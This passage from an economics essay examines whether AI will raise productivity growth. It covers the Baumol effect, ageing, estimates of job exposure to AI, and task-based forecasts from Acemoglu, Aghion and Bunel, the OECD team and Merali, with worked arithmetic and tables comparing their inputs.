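The proof compares two exponents. When workers can move, the ratio of the fast sector's share to the slow sector's changes with relative productivity raised to the power (elasticity − 1), as in the worked example. When workers can't move, the power is (elasticity − 1) / elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, these powers are −0.5 and −1. In the 60/40 example, preventing workers from moving would leave the exposed part with 36% of the economy after 20 years instead of 48%. Overall growth would have slowed to 1.8% instead of 2.4%, and output per worker would have risen by 60% instead of 69%. At an elasticity of zero, preventing workers from moving would do even more harm. Extra banking would be useless without extra nursing, so growth would be zero from the start.

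The movement of workers into care is therefore both a sign of the Baumol effect and the economy's best response to it. The economy would grow faster if care also became more productive, but a country that stopped workers from moving into care would make itself poorer.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to 65 American industries over the next decade. They find that the Baumol effect only slightly reduces AI's contribution if either buyers respond strongly enough to prices or workers and capital can move freely.

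The Baumol effect is a weak objection to forecasts of moderate gains from AI over the next ten years, because such gains barely change each sector's share of the economy. Suppose AI makes the exposed 60% of the economy grow one percentage point a year faster than the rest for a decade. With an elasticity of 0.5 and mobile workers, the exposed share falls only to about 59%, and AI's contribution to overall growth falls from 0.60 to 0.59 points a year. The objection becomes serious when somebody predicts very rapid growth in part of the economy for several decades.

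Policy partly determines how freely workers can move, which is why the OECD team recommends retraining and well-functioning capital markets. The proof implies that the obstacles to changing jobs that Pissarides listed in Beijing all make the drag worse. Policy can reduce the Baumol effect but not remove it, which is another reason to doubt his "whatever we do".

Similar bottlenecks can arise among the tasks within a single firm or production process, and they matter more for very capable AI.

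### Ageing pulls in two directions

An older population needs more care, so work can shift into a sector with slow productivity growth even if prices don't change. *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), a commentary by the economic data firm Haver Analytics, reports that employment in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. The sector's share of jobs was approaching 14% to 15%. If most new jobs are in care, even large productivity improvements in clinics may only offset the drag on overall growth.

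The direct loss is modest, though. If 5% of workers moved from jobs where productivity grows by 2% a year to jobs where it does not grow, overall growth would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. Some of that loss might also be measurement error. Public health care has no market price, and statisticians find it hard to count shorter waits or fewer errors as extra output.

Ageing also makes workers scarce, which gives firms a reason to invest in machines. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this effect has been strong. The paper compares countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020, allowing for income and the numbers of younger and older workers in 1970. One fewer birth a year per 100 people was associated with 26.8% higher GDP per working-age adult, while total GDP was about the same. Countries with lower birth rates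 also had faster TFP growth and a larger share of patents for labour-saving technology.

The 26.8% figure is for a change of one birth per 100 people, which differs from a change in the fertility rate, the number of children per woman. That change is very large, since the world average fell only from 3.78 to 1.71 births per 100 people between 1950 and 2025. The figure is also a difference in logarithms, so the actual gap is closer to 31%. The paper's main table, which covers 107 countries, has a smaller estimate of 0.23, which is about 26%, or 0.46 percentage points of growth a year for fifty years.

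That estimate drops to 0.04 (standard error 0.12) when Acemoglu and colleagues also account for schooling, urbanisation and continent, so it could easily be zero. When they split the half-century into two 25-year periods, the estimate with the same controls is 0.11 (standard error 0.06). The American evidence is firmer, but the effect is smaller. Across 722 local labour markets, one fewer birth per 100 people went with wages about 16% higher after sixty years, or about 7% higher with the full set of controls.

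The team studied deaths in the Second World War to find out whether a shortage of young workers or a smaller population caused the gains. Higher military deaths, which were mainly among the young, were associated with higher GDP per worker later on, while higher total war deaths were associated with lower GDP per worker. This supports the idea that firms respond to a shortage of young workers in particular.

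The economics blog Noahpinion objects that fewer people means fewer customers, and so less reason to buy robots or invent things. It cites an earlier study by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, in which a growing population increased innovation in medicines. The objection is sound in principle, but if total GDP did hold up where birth rates were low, the market did not shrink in money terms.

The main table's estimate implies that if the birth rate were lower by half a birth per 100 people, GDP per working-age adult would grow about 0.2 percentage points a year faster. That could outweigh the loss from a moderate shift into care, but it is far less than the 1.3 points needed to return America to its post-war pace. The data stop in 2019, before people born in 1950 turned 70, so they exclude the years when that generation will need the most care.

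## Are four in ten jobs really out of AI's reach?

How much the slow sectors hold back growth depends on how much of the economy AI does not affect. Pissarides put this share at up to 40% of jobs, while published estimates range from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers broadly agree that office work is among the most exposed to AI and manual work among the least. They differ on how much of a job AI must be able to help with before they count the job as exposed.

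### How researchers measure exposure

Most studies start with a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually from O*NET, a US government database. People or a language model then rate each task by whether AI could do it or speed it up. The researchers add up the ratings for each occupation, often giving more weight to the most important tasks, and count the workers whose occupations score above a chosen threshold.

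Suppose a waiter's job consists of 20 equally important tasks and AI could help with three of them, such as taking bookings, answering questions about allergens and adding up bills. The waiter's exposure is then 15%. The job counts as exposed if the threshold is 10%, but as out of AI's reach if the threshold is 50%.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and OpenAI's GPT-4 rate tasks, counting a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. About 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. When the human raters also allowed for other generative models and for software that firms might build around them, up to 49% of workers had at least half their tasks exposed. The unexposed share of workers could therefore be put at 20%, 51% or 81%, depending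 on the threshold and on which AI tools are counted.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, started from human abilities, such as understanding speech, instead of tasks. They rated how closely each ability matches something AI does, such as recognising images or translating. An occupation's score is then

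exposure = sum of (each ability's overlap with AI × its weight in the job) / sum of the weights

where the weight reflects how important the ability is to the job and how complex a form of it the job requires. This produces a ranking. An accountant comes out as more exposed than a roofer, but the scale has no natural zero, so it cannot show what share of jobs AI leaves alone.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) turned that ranking into shares of jobs. In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) split occupations at the median score and called the upper half highly exposed. They then rated whether AI would be more likely to assist or replace people in those occupations, based on factors such as how serious an error would be and whether society would accept a machine's decision. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed because AI is good with text. AI is likely to help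 judges, since few societies would let it rule on a case unsupervised, but it may well replace clerical workers.

In the average advanced economy, 27% of workers were in exposed jobs where AI would probably assist them and 33% were in exposed jobs where it could replace them. The other 40% were in low-exposure jobs. Whether AI assists or replaces workers matters a great deal to them but less to a productivity forecast, because output per hour can rise whether AI replaces a clerk or helps a judge work faster.

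### Where the 40% may come from

The IMF's estimate of the share of jobs with low exposure to AI is the most likely source of Pissarides's figure. It was widely circulated, and Business Today's *AI ‘tsunami’ will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, repeated at Davos in January 2026 that AI would affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies. But no study is named in the interview, so this link is a guess.

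The 40% figure also fits the United States better than Britain, the country Pissarides was talking about. The IMF considers almost 70% of British jobs highly exposed. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) uses IMF estimates that put the low-exposure share at 33% in Britain, 41% in the United States and 42% in the average advanced economy. The British share is still consistent with "up to 40%", though it makes that limit look high. The figure is also easy to confuse with the IMF's estimate that 40% of jobs worldwide *are* exposed.

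If the figure did come from the IMF, it shows much less than Pissarides's remark implies. Splitting a ranking at its median puts roughly half of all occupations in the low group, whatever AI can do. In rich countries, less than half of workers are in that group because more people work in offices. If AI became twice as capable at everything, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the 40%. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only relative. Yet they describe low-exposure occupations, among them dishwashers and performers, as having "minimal or no potential for AI application", which a relative measure cannot establish.

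By contrast, in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Jeff Dwan-O'Reilly, an economist at the Greater London Authority, sorted jobs by how much of the work generative AI tools can already do. He classed 46% of London's workers and 38% of Britain's as exposed, according to Antena 3's *Șoc pe piața muncii, la Londra*. That leaves 62% of British workers unexposed, far more than Pissarides's ceiling. Only 6% of London's workers were in the top group, whose jobs consist almost entirely of tasks AI could do.

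| Source | Workers | What counts as exposed | Share not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | United States | At least 10% of tasks | About 20% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | United States | At least half of tasks | About 81% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, allowing for added software | United States | At least half of tasks | At least 51% |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues | Advanced economies | Occupation in the upper half of the ranking | About 40% |
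| UK government, using IMF estimates | United States | Occupation in the upper half of the ranking | 41% |
| UK government, using IMF estimates | United Kingdom | Occupation in the upper half of the ranking | 33% |
| Dwan-O'Reilly | United Kingdom | Job classed as exposed to generative AI | 62% |

The newest official American measure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, groups occupations by their exposure relative to one another and does not estimate the share of jobs out of AI's reach. The statistics agency published it to accompany its employment projections for 2025–35. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agency combined five existing sources, three theoretical and two based on what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The most exposed group has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives.

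All the theoretical ratings age quickly. Felten and his co-authors published theirs before ChatGPT existed, and Eloundou and colleagues published theirs in the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The UK government's review also warns that researchers have done little to check the ratings against what later happened in workplaces. Economists still use exposure shares in growth forecasts, so an arbitrary threshold can affect an estimate of future GDP.

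### What people actually use AI for

Records of actual use remove some of the guesswork. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) scored occupations by combining ratings of what language models could do with data on what people used them for at work. They gave more weight to uses that automate a task than to uses that assist a person. They found that actual use covered only a fraction of what was feasible. Computer programmers scored highest, at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1%, according to NDTV's *AI May Not Replace Every Job*.

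Chat records cover only the people who use a particular product, and it is often hard to tell which occupation a conversation belongs to. A survey can include people who never use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers about specific tasks. In 80% of occupations and 40% of tasks, at least one worker in five used generative AI for work. But in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half did, a pattern that Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow".

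The best theoretical scores explained only about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, and they were far off for some occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Equitable Growth's summary of the survey, reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, while their exposure score implied 61%. These workers handle sensitive records, an obstacle that a rating of technical feasibility leaves out.

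Google found a similar pattern in nearly 15 million interactions with its AI products in April 2026, TechInformed reports. People used them for work in most occupations, but only 3% of occupations showed AI use in more than three-quarters of their tasks.

On this evidence AI affects most jobs, but few of them heavily, so dividing the workforce into an exposed 60% and an unexposed 40% is misleading. Pissarides made a similar point in Cyprus a few months before the interview, when he argued that AI affects tasks in almost every profession, Politis reported. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that up to 40% of jobs are not exposed, unless he meant that AI affects some of them too lightly to matter.

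### Nursing, task by task

Nursing, one of the two examples in Bloomberg's story, involves far more paperwork than the example suggests. Ann Hendrich and colleagues recorded how nurses on general wards in American hospitals spent their shifts, in *A 36-Hospital Time and Motion Study* (2008). The table shows shares of the time the nurses spent on nursing itself, which was a little over three-quarters of the total. The right-hand column is a judgement about current AI and does not come from the study.

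| Activity | Share of nursing time | What AI could take on |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 35% | Most of it, such as drafting notes from speech and filling in forms |
| Coordinating care | 21% | Part of it, such as scheduling, handover summaries and chasing test results |
| Direct patient care | 19% | Very little, since lifting, washing and dressing wounds need hands |
| Giving medication | 17% | Checking doses and interactions, but not giving the drug |
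| Assessing patients and taking vital signs | 7% | Spotting patients who are getting worse and helping with triage (deciding who needs attention first) |

Documentation took up a little over a quarter of the whole shift. If AI halved it, nurses would save about 13% of their hours and could care for about 15% more patients in the same time. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.4% a year. The gain would happen only once, and the estimate is rough because most American hospitals have switched from paper to electronic records since 2008 and British wards may differ. Nurses might also spend the saved time with the patients they already have, which would benefit those patients but probably wouldn't raise measured productivity.

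The privacy and safety rules that seem to hold back medical secretaries apply to nurses too, so the gain could arrive slowly, but it would not be zero. Nurses also may not belong to the IMF's 40%. The IMF uses an international classification that counts registered nurses as professionals, and Cazzaniga and colleagues found that professional jobs in Britain tend to be highly exposed to AI. Care assistants, who do more of the lifting and washing, fit Pissarides's argument better. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of British job adverts for care work mentioned AI, compared with 9.4% of all adverts, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two*.

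### Hospitality

In hotels and restaurants, exposure to AI varies mostly between jobs. Receptionists are in Dwan-O'Reilly's most exposed group, because AI can already handle most bookings, enquiries and bills. Dishwashers are in the IMF's low-exposure group. Managers are somewhere in between, because software can help set rotas, stock orders and room prices, but staff and guests want to deal with a person.

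Most of the hours go into cooking, serving and cleaning, which limits the gain. If, for example, bookings, rotas, orders and accounts took up 15% of a hotel's staff hours and AI halved that, output per hour would rise by about 8%, a one-time gain. Pissarides's case is stronger here than for nursing, although even 8% over a decade would be a noticeable improvement for a sector with little growth.

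Customers may also change what they buy. If more people order through an app and collect the food themselves, a restaurant needs fewer waiters per meal, even though no machine can wait tables. Exposure scores miss this change because they are based on a fixed list of tasks.

### Can productivity rise in a job that AI does not touch?

Pissarides said that jobs not exposed to AI "are not going to get productivity gains because of AI". That follows only if AI can raise a job's productivity solely by changing the tasks of that job. A hospital ward's output, for example, depends on much more than what its nurses do. If AI helps chemists find a drug that cuts the average stay from five days to four, the same beds can take 25% more patients. Nurses' output per hour would rise by somewhat less than that, because the patients in those beds would on average be sicker and need more care each day. No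 exposure index would record this gain, because the nurses' own tasks would not change.

Better logistics and management work in a similar way. A restaurant that can predict how many people will come on a rainy Tuesday throws away less food and has fewer cooks standing idle. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such links between occupations and assumes that the tasks in each job do not change.

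These indirect gains are real, but nobody has shown that they would be large. New drugs take years to test, and hospitals already use forecasting software. Filippucci and other OECD economists project that AI's gains over the next decade will be smallest in industries that rely on manual tasks. Pissarides is therefore roughly right about where the gains will be smallest, but wrong if he meant that there will be none.

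### Robots in physical work

The exposure studies behind the 40% figure mostly rate jobs by their exposure to software. Cazzaniga and colleagues say their study does not account for AI combined with robotics. If robots become able to cook, clean and lift, the unexposed share of jobs could shrink quickly.

Pissarides explained in Beijing that factories adopted robots first because assembly work breaks down easily into separate steps. Carmakers have begun testing humanoid robots in factories too, where the space is already designed around machines. In 2024 Mercedes-Benz agreed to try out Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, on repetitive jobs such as carrying parts to the workers who assemble them.

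Language models can also help run robots. Michael Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used Google's language model PaLM to choose the steps for a robot in a mock office kitchen. Given 101 instructions, such as a request for help with a spilled drink, the system chose a correct sequence of steps 84% of the time, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. The robot had learned its movements separately, so a better language model alone would not have made it more dexterous.

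A working kitchen or a hospital needs much greater reliability. Even a robot that succeeds 96% of the time at each step, with independent errors, gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 44% of the time. A person can pick up a part that a warehouse robot drops, but a hospital robot's mistake might injure a patient. Cleaning and kitchen work will probably change well before nursing does, because mistakes there do less harm.

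Robots are unlikely to transform care or catering in the next few years, but they might over several decades. So they matter less to the forecast Pissarides gave Bloomberg than to his open-ended claim in Newcastle.

### Have exposed jobs been disappearing?

If exposure scores predict AI's effect on jobs, employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations should eventually diverge. The clearest sign of this so far is among young Americans. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, up to June 2026, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations within each age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in more exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). An earlier version, published in 2025, put the gap at 13%.

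The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean a fifth of these jobs have gone. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in exposed jobs. Overall employment held up, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

That last finding helps separate AI from other causes. According to the UK government's review, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, has argued that higher interest rates may explain weak hiring in exposed fields such as finance and information. Higher rates should hurt experienced workers in those fields too, but the payroll data show no sign of this. Interest rates could still be part of the explanation, because firms under pressure often stop hiring before they dismiss people, and a hiring freeze affects young workers first.

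*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025), a Danish study, looked at actual use of AI instead of exposure and reached a different result. It surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It found no measurable effect of AI on either, even among early adopters and daily users. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs at a different rate from others. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks alone, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems of late 2026.

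British evidence also gives little support to the idea that AI has caused widespread job losses. Job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, compared with 21% in less exposed ones, according to McKinsey figures in the UK government's review. But vacancies in exposed roles were already falling before ChatGPT appeared and have risen since the summer of 2024 (Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026)). In a written answer in November 2026, a minister said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" (UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026)).

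Low exposure to AI has not kept British jobs safe. Hospitality accounted for 53% of the country's job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The think tank British Progress found that employment in the most exposed occupations had grown by 5% to 10%, depending on the measure, while employment in the least exposed, such as bricklaying and street cleaning, had fallen by 2% to 4% (*Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*).

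The Baumol effect would move workers in the opposite direction, out of jobs that AI makes more productive and into jobs that it does not. One explanation for the British figures is that AI has not yet raised productivity much in exposed jobs, which would fit Pissarides's remark that there is little sign of a boost so far. Another is that customers buy much more of this work as it gets cheaper, which would mean that the elasticity of substitution is above one and the drag he fears would be weaker. Employment figures alone cannot show which explanation is right because they do not measure how much each worker produces.

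## How much growth do task-by-task estimates add up to?

Experiments on single tasks, such as answering a customer or drafting a report, can show how much more a person produces with AI, which employment figures do not. Several economists have used such results to estimate the effect on the whole economy, multiplying each saving by the share of the economy it applies to. Daron Acemoglu's low forecast, which one news outlet cited alongside Pissarides's remarks, comes from this method. Others have used it to reach totals ten or even thirty times as large.

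### From one task to the whole economy

The method relies on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten. A small saving on a task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy:

TFP gain = sum over tasks of (task's share of GDP × proportional saving on the task)

If answering customers' emails accounts for 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

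The formula leaves out many knock-on effects, but these matter only when the savings are large. When emails become cheaper to answer, for example, firms may answer more of them and move staff to other work, and prices will shift elsewhere. In a competitive economy, though, firms have already divided their spending so that an extra pound brings in about the same wherever they spend it. Moving a little work from one task to another therefore gains them almost nothing.

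The theorem is a useful check on forecasts of large productivity gains. For AI to raise TFP by 10%, it would have to cut costs by, for example, about 20% across half of the economy or 50% across a fifth of it.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu (2024) based his estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* on which tasks AI can affect, how many of those tasks firms will find it profitable to give to AI within ten years, and how much they will save.

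For the first number, he used the GPT-4 version of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, and he weighted each occupation by its total wages. By this measure, AI can affect 20% of the work Americans do.

The profitable share comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. They estimated that automation would pay for itself in 23% of the tasks such software could do. Acemoglu had no similar estimate for language models, so he applied the 23% to every exposed task. The result is 4.6% of GDP, which the Israeli article reports as "about 5% of tasks."

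For the saving, he averaged two experiments, one on writing (40%) and one on customer service (14%), and got 27%. This is a saving on labour only. In the industries concerned, labour makes up 53.5% of costs, so the total cost of an affected task falls by 14.4%. The whole calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or a rise in TFP of 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

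Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Diagnosing a patient or hiring someone has neither. He classed 73% of the exposed work as easy and assumed a labour saving of 7% on the rest, half the customer service figure, which lowers the total to 0.53%. He makes clear that the 7% is a guess. Earlier versions of the paper had about 0.7% and 0.55%, and the press still quotes the 0.55%.

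Output per worker would rise somewhat more than TFP, since firms buy more equipment as they become more productive. Allowing for this, Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.9% to 1.2% over the decade, or up to about 1.6% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation.

Changing one input at a time makes little difference, so the total would be large only if several inputs were wrong in the same direction. If he includes an experiment on programming, the TFP gain rises to 0.89%. If AI's costs fall by 10% a year, the profitable share rises to 30% and the gain to about 0.9%.

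That is possible, and the 23% is the most doubtful of the four. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, point out that it reflects costs at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. In the same study's scenarios, the profitable share reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year. Bontadini and colleagues found that the posted prices of leading language models have fallen by about 24.5% a year. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost, since firms also pay for data and programming. He is right about that, but 23% still looks too low for the 2030s.

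### What the experiments measured

Only the saving per task comes from experiments. Filippucci and colleagues list seven of these experiments in an appendix, all of which tested tools from 2020 to 2023.

| Task | Who took part | When | Effect as reported | Implied rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Call-centre staff, mostly in the Philippines | 2020–21 | 15% more output | 15% |
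| Programming | Freelance developers | 2022 | 56% less time | 126% |
| Professional writing | American graduates | 2022 | 40% less time | 67% |
| Consulting | American consultants | 2023 | 39% better quality | 39% |
| Emails and other text work | British adults of working age | 2023 | 29% less time | 41% |
| Programming | Staff at Microsoft, Accenture and another firm | 2022–23 | 26% more output | 26% |
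| Programming | Staff at Ant Group in China | 2023 | 53% more output (in logarithms) | 70% |

The reported effects average 37%, or 31% without the programming studies, whose large gains are also the least precise. But these averages mix time saved with extra output. If a report that used to take an hour now takes 40% less time, it takes 36 minutes, and a worker who could write one report an hour can write 60/36, or 1.67. A 40% cut in time therefore means 67% more output per hour. In general,

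extra output = 1 / (1 − share of time saved) − 1

A small saving raises output by nearly the same percentage, but a 56% saving more than doubles it. The seven effects average about 55% when all are converted to output gains, or 41% without programming. Converted to savings, they average about a third, or 28% without programming. Acemoglu's 27% and the OECD team's 30% are therefore both fair summaries of these experiments. The team calls its figure conservative because output gains average around 50%, but a 50% gain in output is equivalent to a saving of only a third.

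It is harder to know whether the savings would hold up outside the experiments. In the writing study, people did tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. In the first programming study, programmers wrote a standard piece of web software for which plenty of examples already existed. The customer service study took place in a real workplace and found the smallest gain, with no improvement among the best fifth of staff. But Aghion and Bunel note that the effect there grew to about 25% within a few months as people got used to the tool.

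Later experiments have found larger effects. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of legal work with gains of 34% to 140%. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models. They did tasks of about 26 minutes, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract. Each task paid $15, plus a $15 bonus for good work. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, equivalent to taking about 45% less time, and their work got better grades. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by a further 8%.

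The gains were much smaller, and not statistically distinguishable from zero, on tasks that required using other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. This is probably weak evidence about AI agents, because the participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools.

Merali also graded what the models produced without human help. On analytical tasks, the best models scored more than 6 out of 7, but people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. The users improved the weaker models' work but made the strongest models' work worse. A firm might therefore gain more by giving some tasks entirely to AI than by giving every employee a chatbot. That would require the kind of reorganisation Pissarides described in Cyprus, which none of these experiments measures.

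### Why do other estimates come out ten times higher?

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel use Acemoglu's formula with other inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Aghion and Bunel estimate that TFP will rise by 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They use a profitable share of 50%, which assumes computing costs fall by 22% a year, and a saving of 40%, an average that includes programming and the later, larger effect in customer service. The lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

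Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60% raises their total the most and has the weakest support. It comes from IMF research and matches the share of American workers in highly exposed occupations, not the share of tasks that are exposed. A judge counts as exposed, for example, but AI will not save 40% of every hour the judge spends in court. If we replace the 60% with Acemoglu's 20% and keep their other figures, the gain falls to 0.23 percentage points a year.

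They also use history to make a forecast. If AI boosts productivity as much as computers did in the United States, productivity growth will rise by 0.8 percentage points a year. If it does as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the rise will be 1.3 points. This forecast can't settle the dispute with Pissarides, because it assumes that AI will match the computer boom, which he denies. In both of their approaches, the extra growth ends once firms have finished adopting AI.

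The OECD team replaces the profitable share with a forecast of how many firms will use AI:

TFP gain in a sector = saving per task × share of tasks exposed × rise in the share of firms using AI

The sector's TFP grows by 4.8% over the decade if the saving is 30%, exposure is 40% and adoption rises by 40 percentage points.

Filippucci and colleagues take their exposure ratings from the same study as Acemoglu but use those made by people, which they consider more robust than GPT-4's. They estimate that the share of tasks exposed ranges from 20% in India to 40% in Luxembourg, or from about 30% to 60% if firms build extra software around the models. Two teams using the same dataset can therefore get results that differ by a factor of two or three.

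For adoption, they count only firms that use AI in their core business, about 4% of firms in the average OECD country. They consider three scenarios, in which this use spreads as slowly as electricity did, as fast as mobile phones did, or at a pace in between, like computers and the internet. In leading countries such as the United States, about 30% of firms would use AI this way by 2034 in the slow scenario and 60% in the fast one. Business use of AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union, which is consistent with the fast scenario if it continues. But many firms have failed to get beyond trials, and a firm that uses AI in its core business may still not use it for every task it could.

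The OECD economists also do not multiply by labour's share of costs. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner frees up a desk and a computer, so the saving applies to capital too. This choice alone nearly doubles the result compared with Acemoglu's method. They also count the benefit to other firms that buy the cheaper services.

Filippucci and colleagues have raised their estimates over time. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) projected that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, which they translate into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put the TFP range at 0.3 to 0.7 points, and in 2026 Filippucci and colleagues raised the upper end to 0.9.

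In their forecasts for the G7 countries, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. One reason is that the most exposed sectors, such as finance, produce only about 15% of output in Italy and Japan. When the team extended the work to other countries, it found that differences in adoption matter even more than the mix of sectors.

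In the 2026 trade model, a country that does not adopt AI pays less for services imported from countries that do, but it also earns less from its exports because competitors' prices fall, which reduces the benefit. Lower export earnings are a particular risk for Britain, which sells a lot of financial and professional services abroad.

### Could AI add 20% in a decade?

Merali reaches by far the largest total. He starts from the 81% gain in his experiment and assumes that models will go on cutting task times by 8% a year. After five years, output per hour on exposed tasks would be 175% higher than without AI. He takes this midpoint as an average for the decade and multiplies:

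0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

Merali's calculation gives a gain of about 20%, but it uses a 175% gain in output where the formula requires a saving. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 1/2.75 of the time for each task, a saving of about 64%. Replacing 1.751 with 0.64 lowers the total to 7.2%. Merali gives no reason in the main text for using the output figure, and refers to "labor cost savings (or productivity boost)" as if the two were interchangeable.

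The 7.2% isn't quite right either, because a saving of 64% is too large for Hulten's theorem, and the outcome depends on how firms respond. Labour on exposed tasks makes up 11.3% of all costs (0.199 × 0.57). If firms need all tasks in fixed proportions, total costs fall by 7.2%, and the same resources produce 7.8% more. If they can use more of the cheaper tasks in place of others, they gain more. For a constant elasticity of substitution *σ* other than one,

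output relative to before = [0.887 + 0.113 × 2.75^(*σ* − 1)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses, output rises by about 10%, and the increase grows to about 12% as the elasticity approaches one. The formula gives exactly Merali's 20% when the elasticity is two, but he does not argue for a value that high, and most of this literature assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

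Merali also drops the profitable share, arguing that running a model costs next to nothing compared with a professional's wage. That may be true, but dropping the share means assuming that every firm uses AI for every exposed task. If only 60% did, as in the OECD's fast case, the 7.2% would shrink to 4.3%. He also keeps exposure at the 20% estimated in 2023, which makes his estimate lower, since models that improve for another decade will surely be able to help with more tasks.

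The table compares the inputs. The multiples show how far each one raises the result relative to Acemoglu's.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Exposed tasks or firms where AI is used | Saving per task | Labour's share of costs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% (×3.0) | 50% (×2.2) | 40% (×1.5) | 0.57 (×1.1) | 6.8% (×10) |
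| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | Up to 40%, or 60% with added software (up to ×2 or ×3) | About 30–60% (×1.3 to ×2.6) | 30% (×1.1) | Not applied (×1.9) | About 3–7% (×5 to ×11) |
| Merali, as published | 20% (×1.0) | 100% (×4.3) | 175% (×6.5) | 0.57 (×1.1) | 19.9% (×30) |
| Merali, with a 64% saving | 20% (×1.0) | 100% (×4.3) | 64% (×2.4) | 0.57 (×1.1) | 7.2% (×11) |

Apart from Merali's 175%, the economists disagree much less about the savings than about how many tasks AI will reach and how widely firms will use it. Of these inputs, experiments have measured only the savings.

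Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* used real conversations with Claude instead of experiments, and put the potential boost to American labour productivity at 1.8 percentage points a year over the next decade. But Claude itself estimated how much time each task had saved, and the conversations do not show how long people spent checking or correcting the work afterwards. The estimate fell by about half when Anthropic allowed for tasks that Claude fails to complete, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

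### Would these gains bring back fast growth?

The estimates can be compared with past growth only if they are expressed as growth in output per hour. Acemoglu's comes to about 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points for total factor productivity becomes about 1.2 with the conversion Acemoglu uses. The OECD's range for Britain and the United States, 0.4 to 1.3 points, is already for output per hour.

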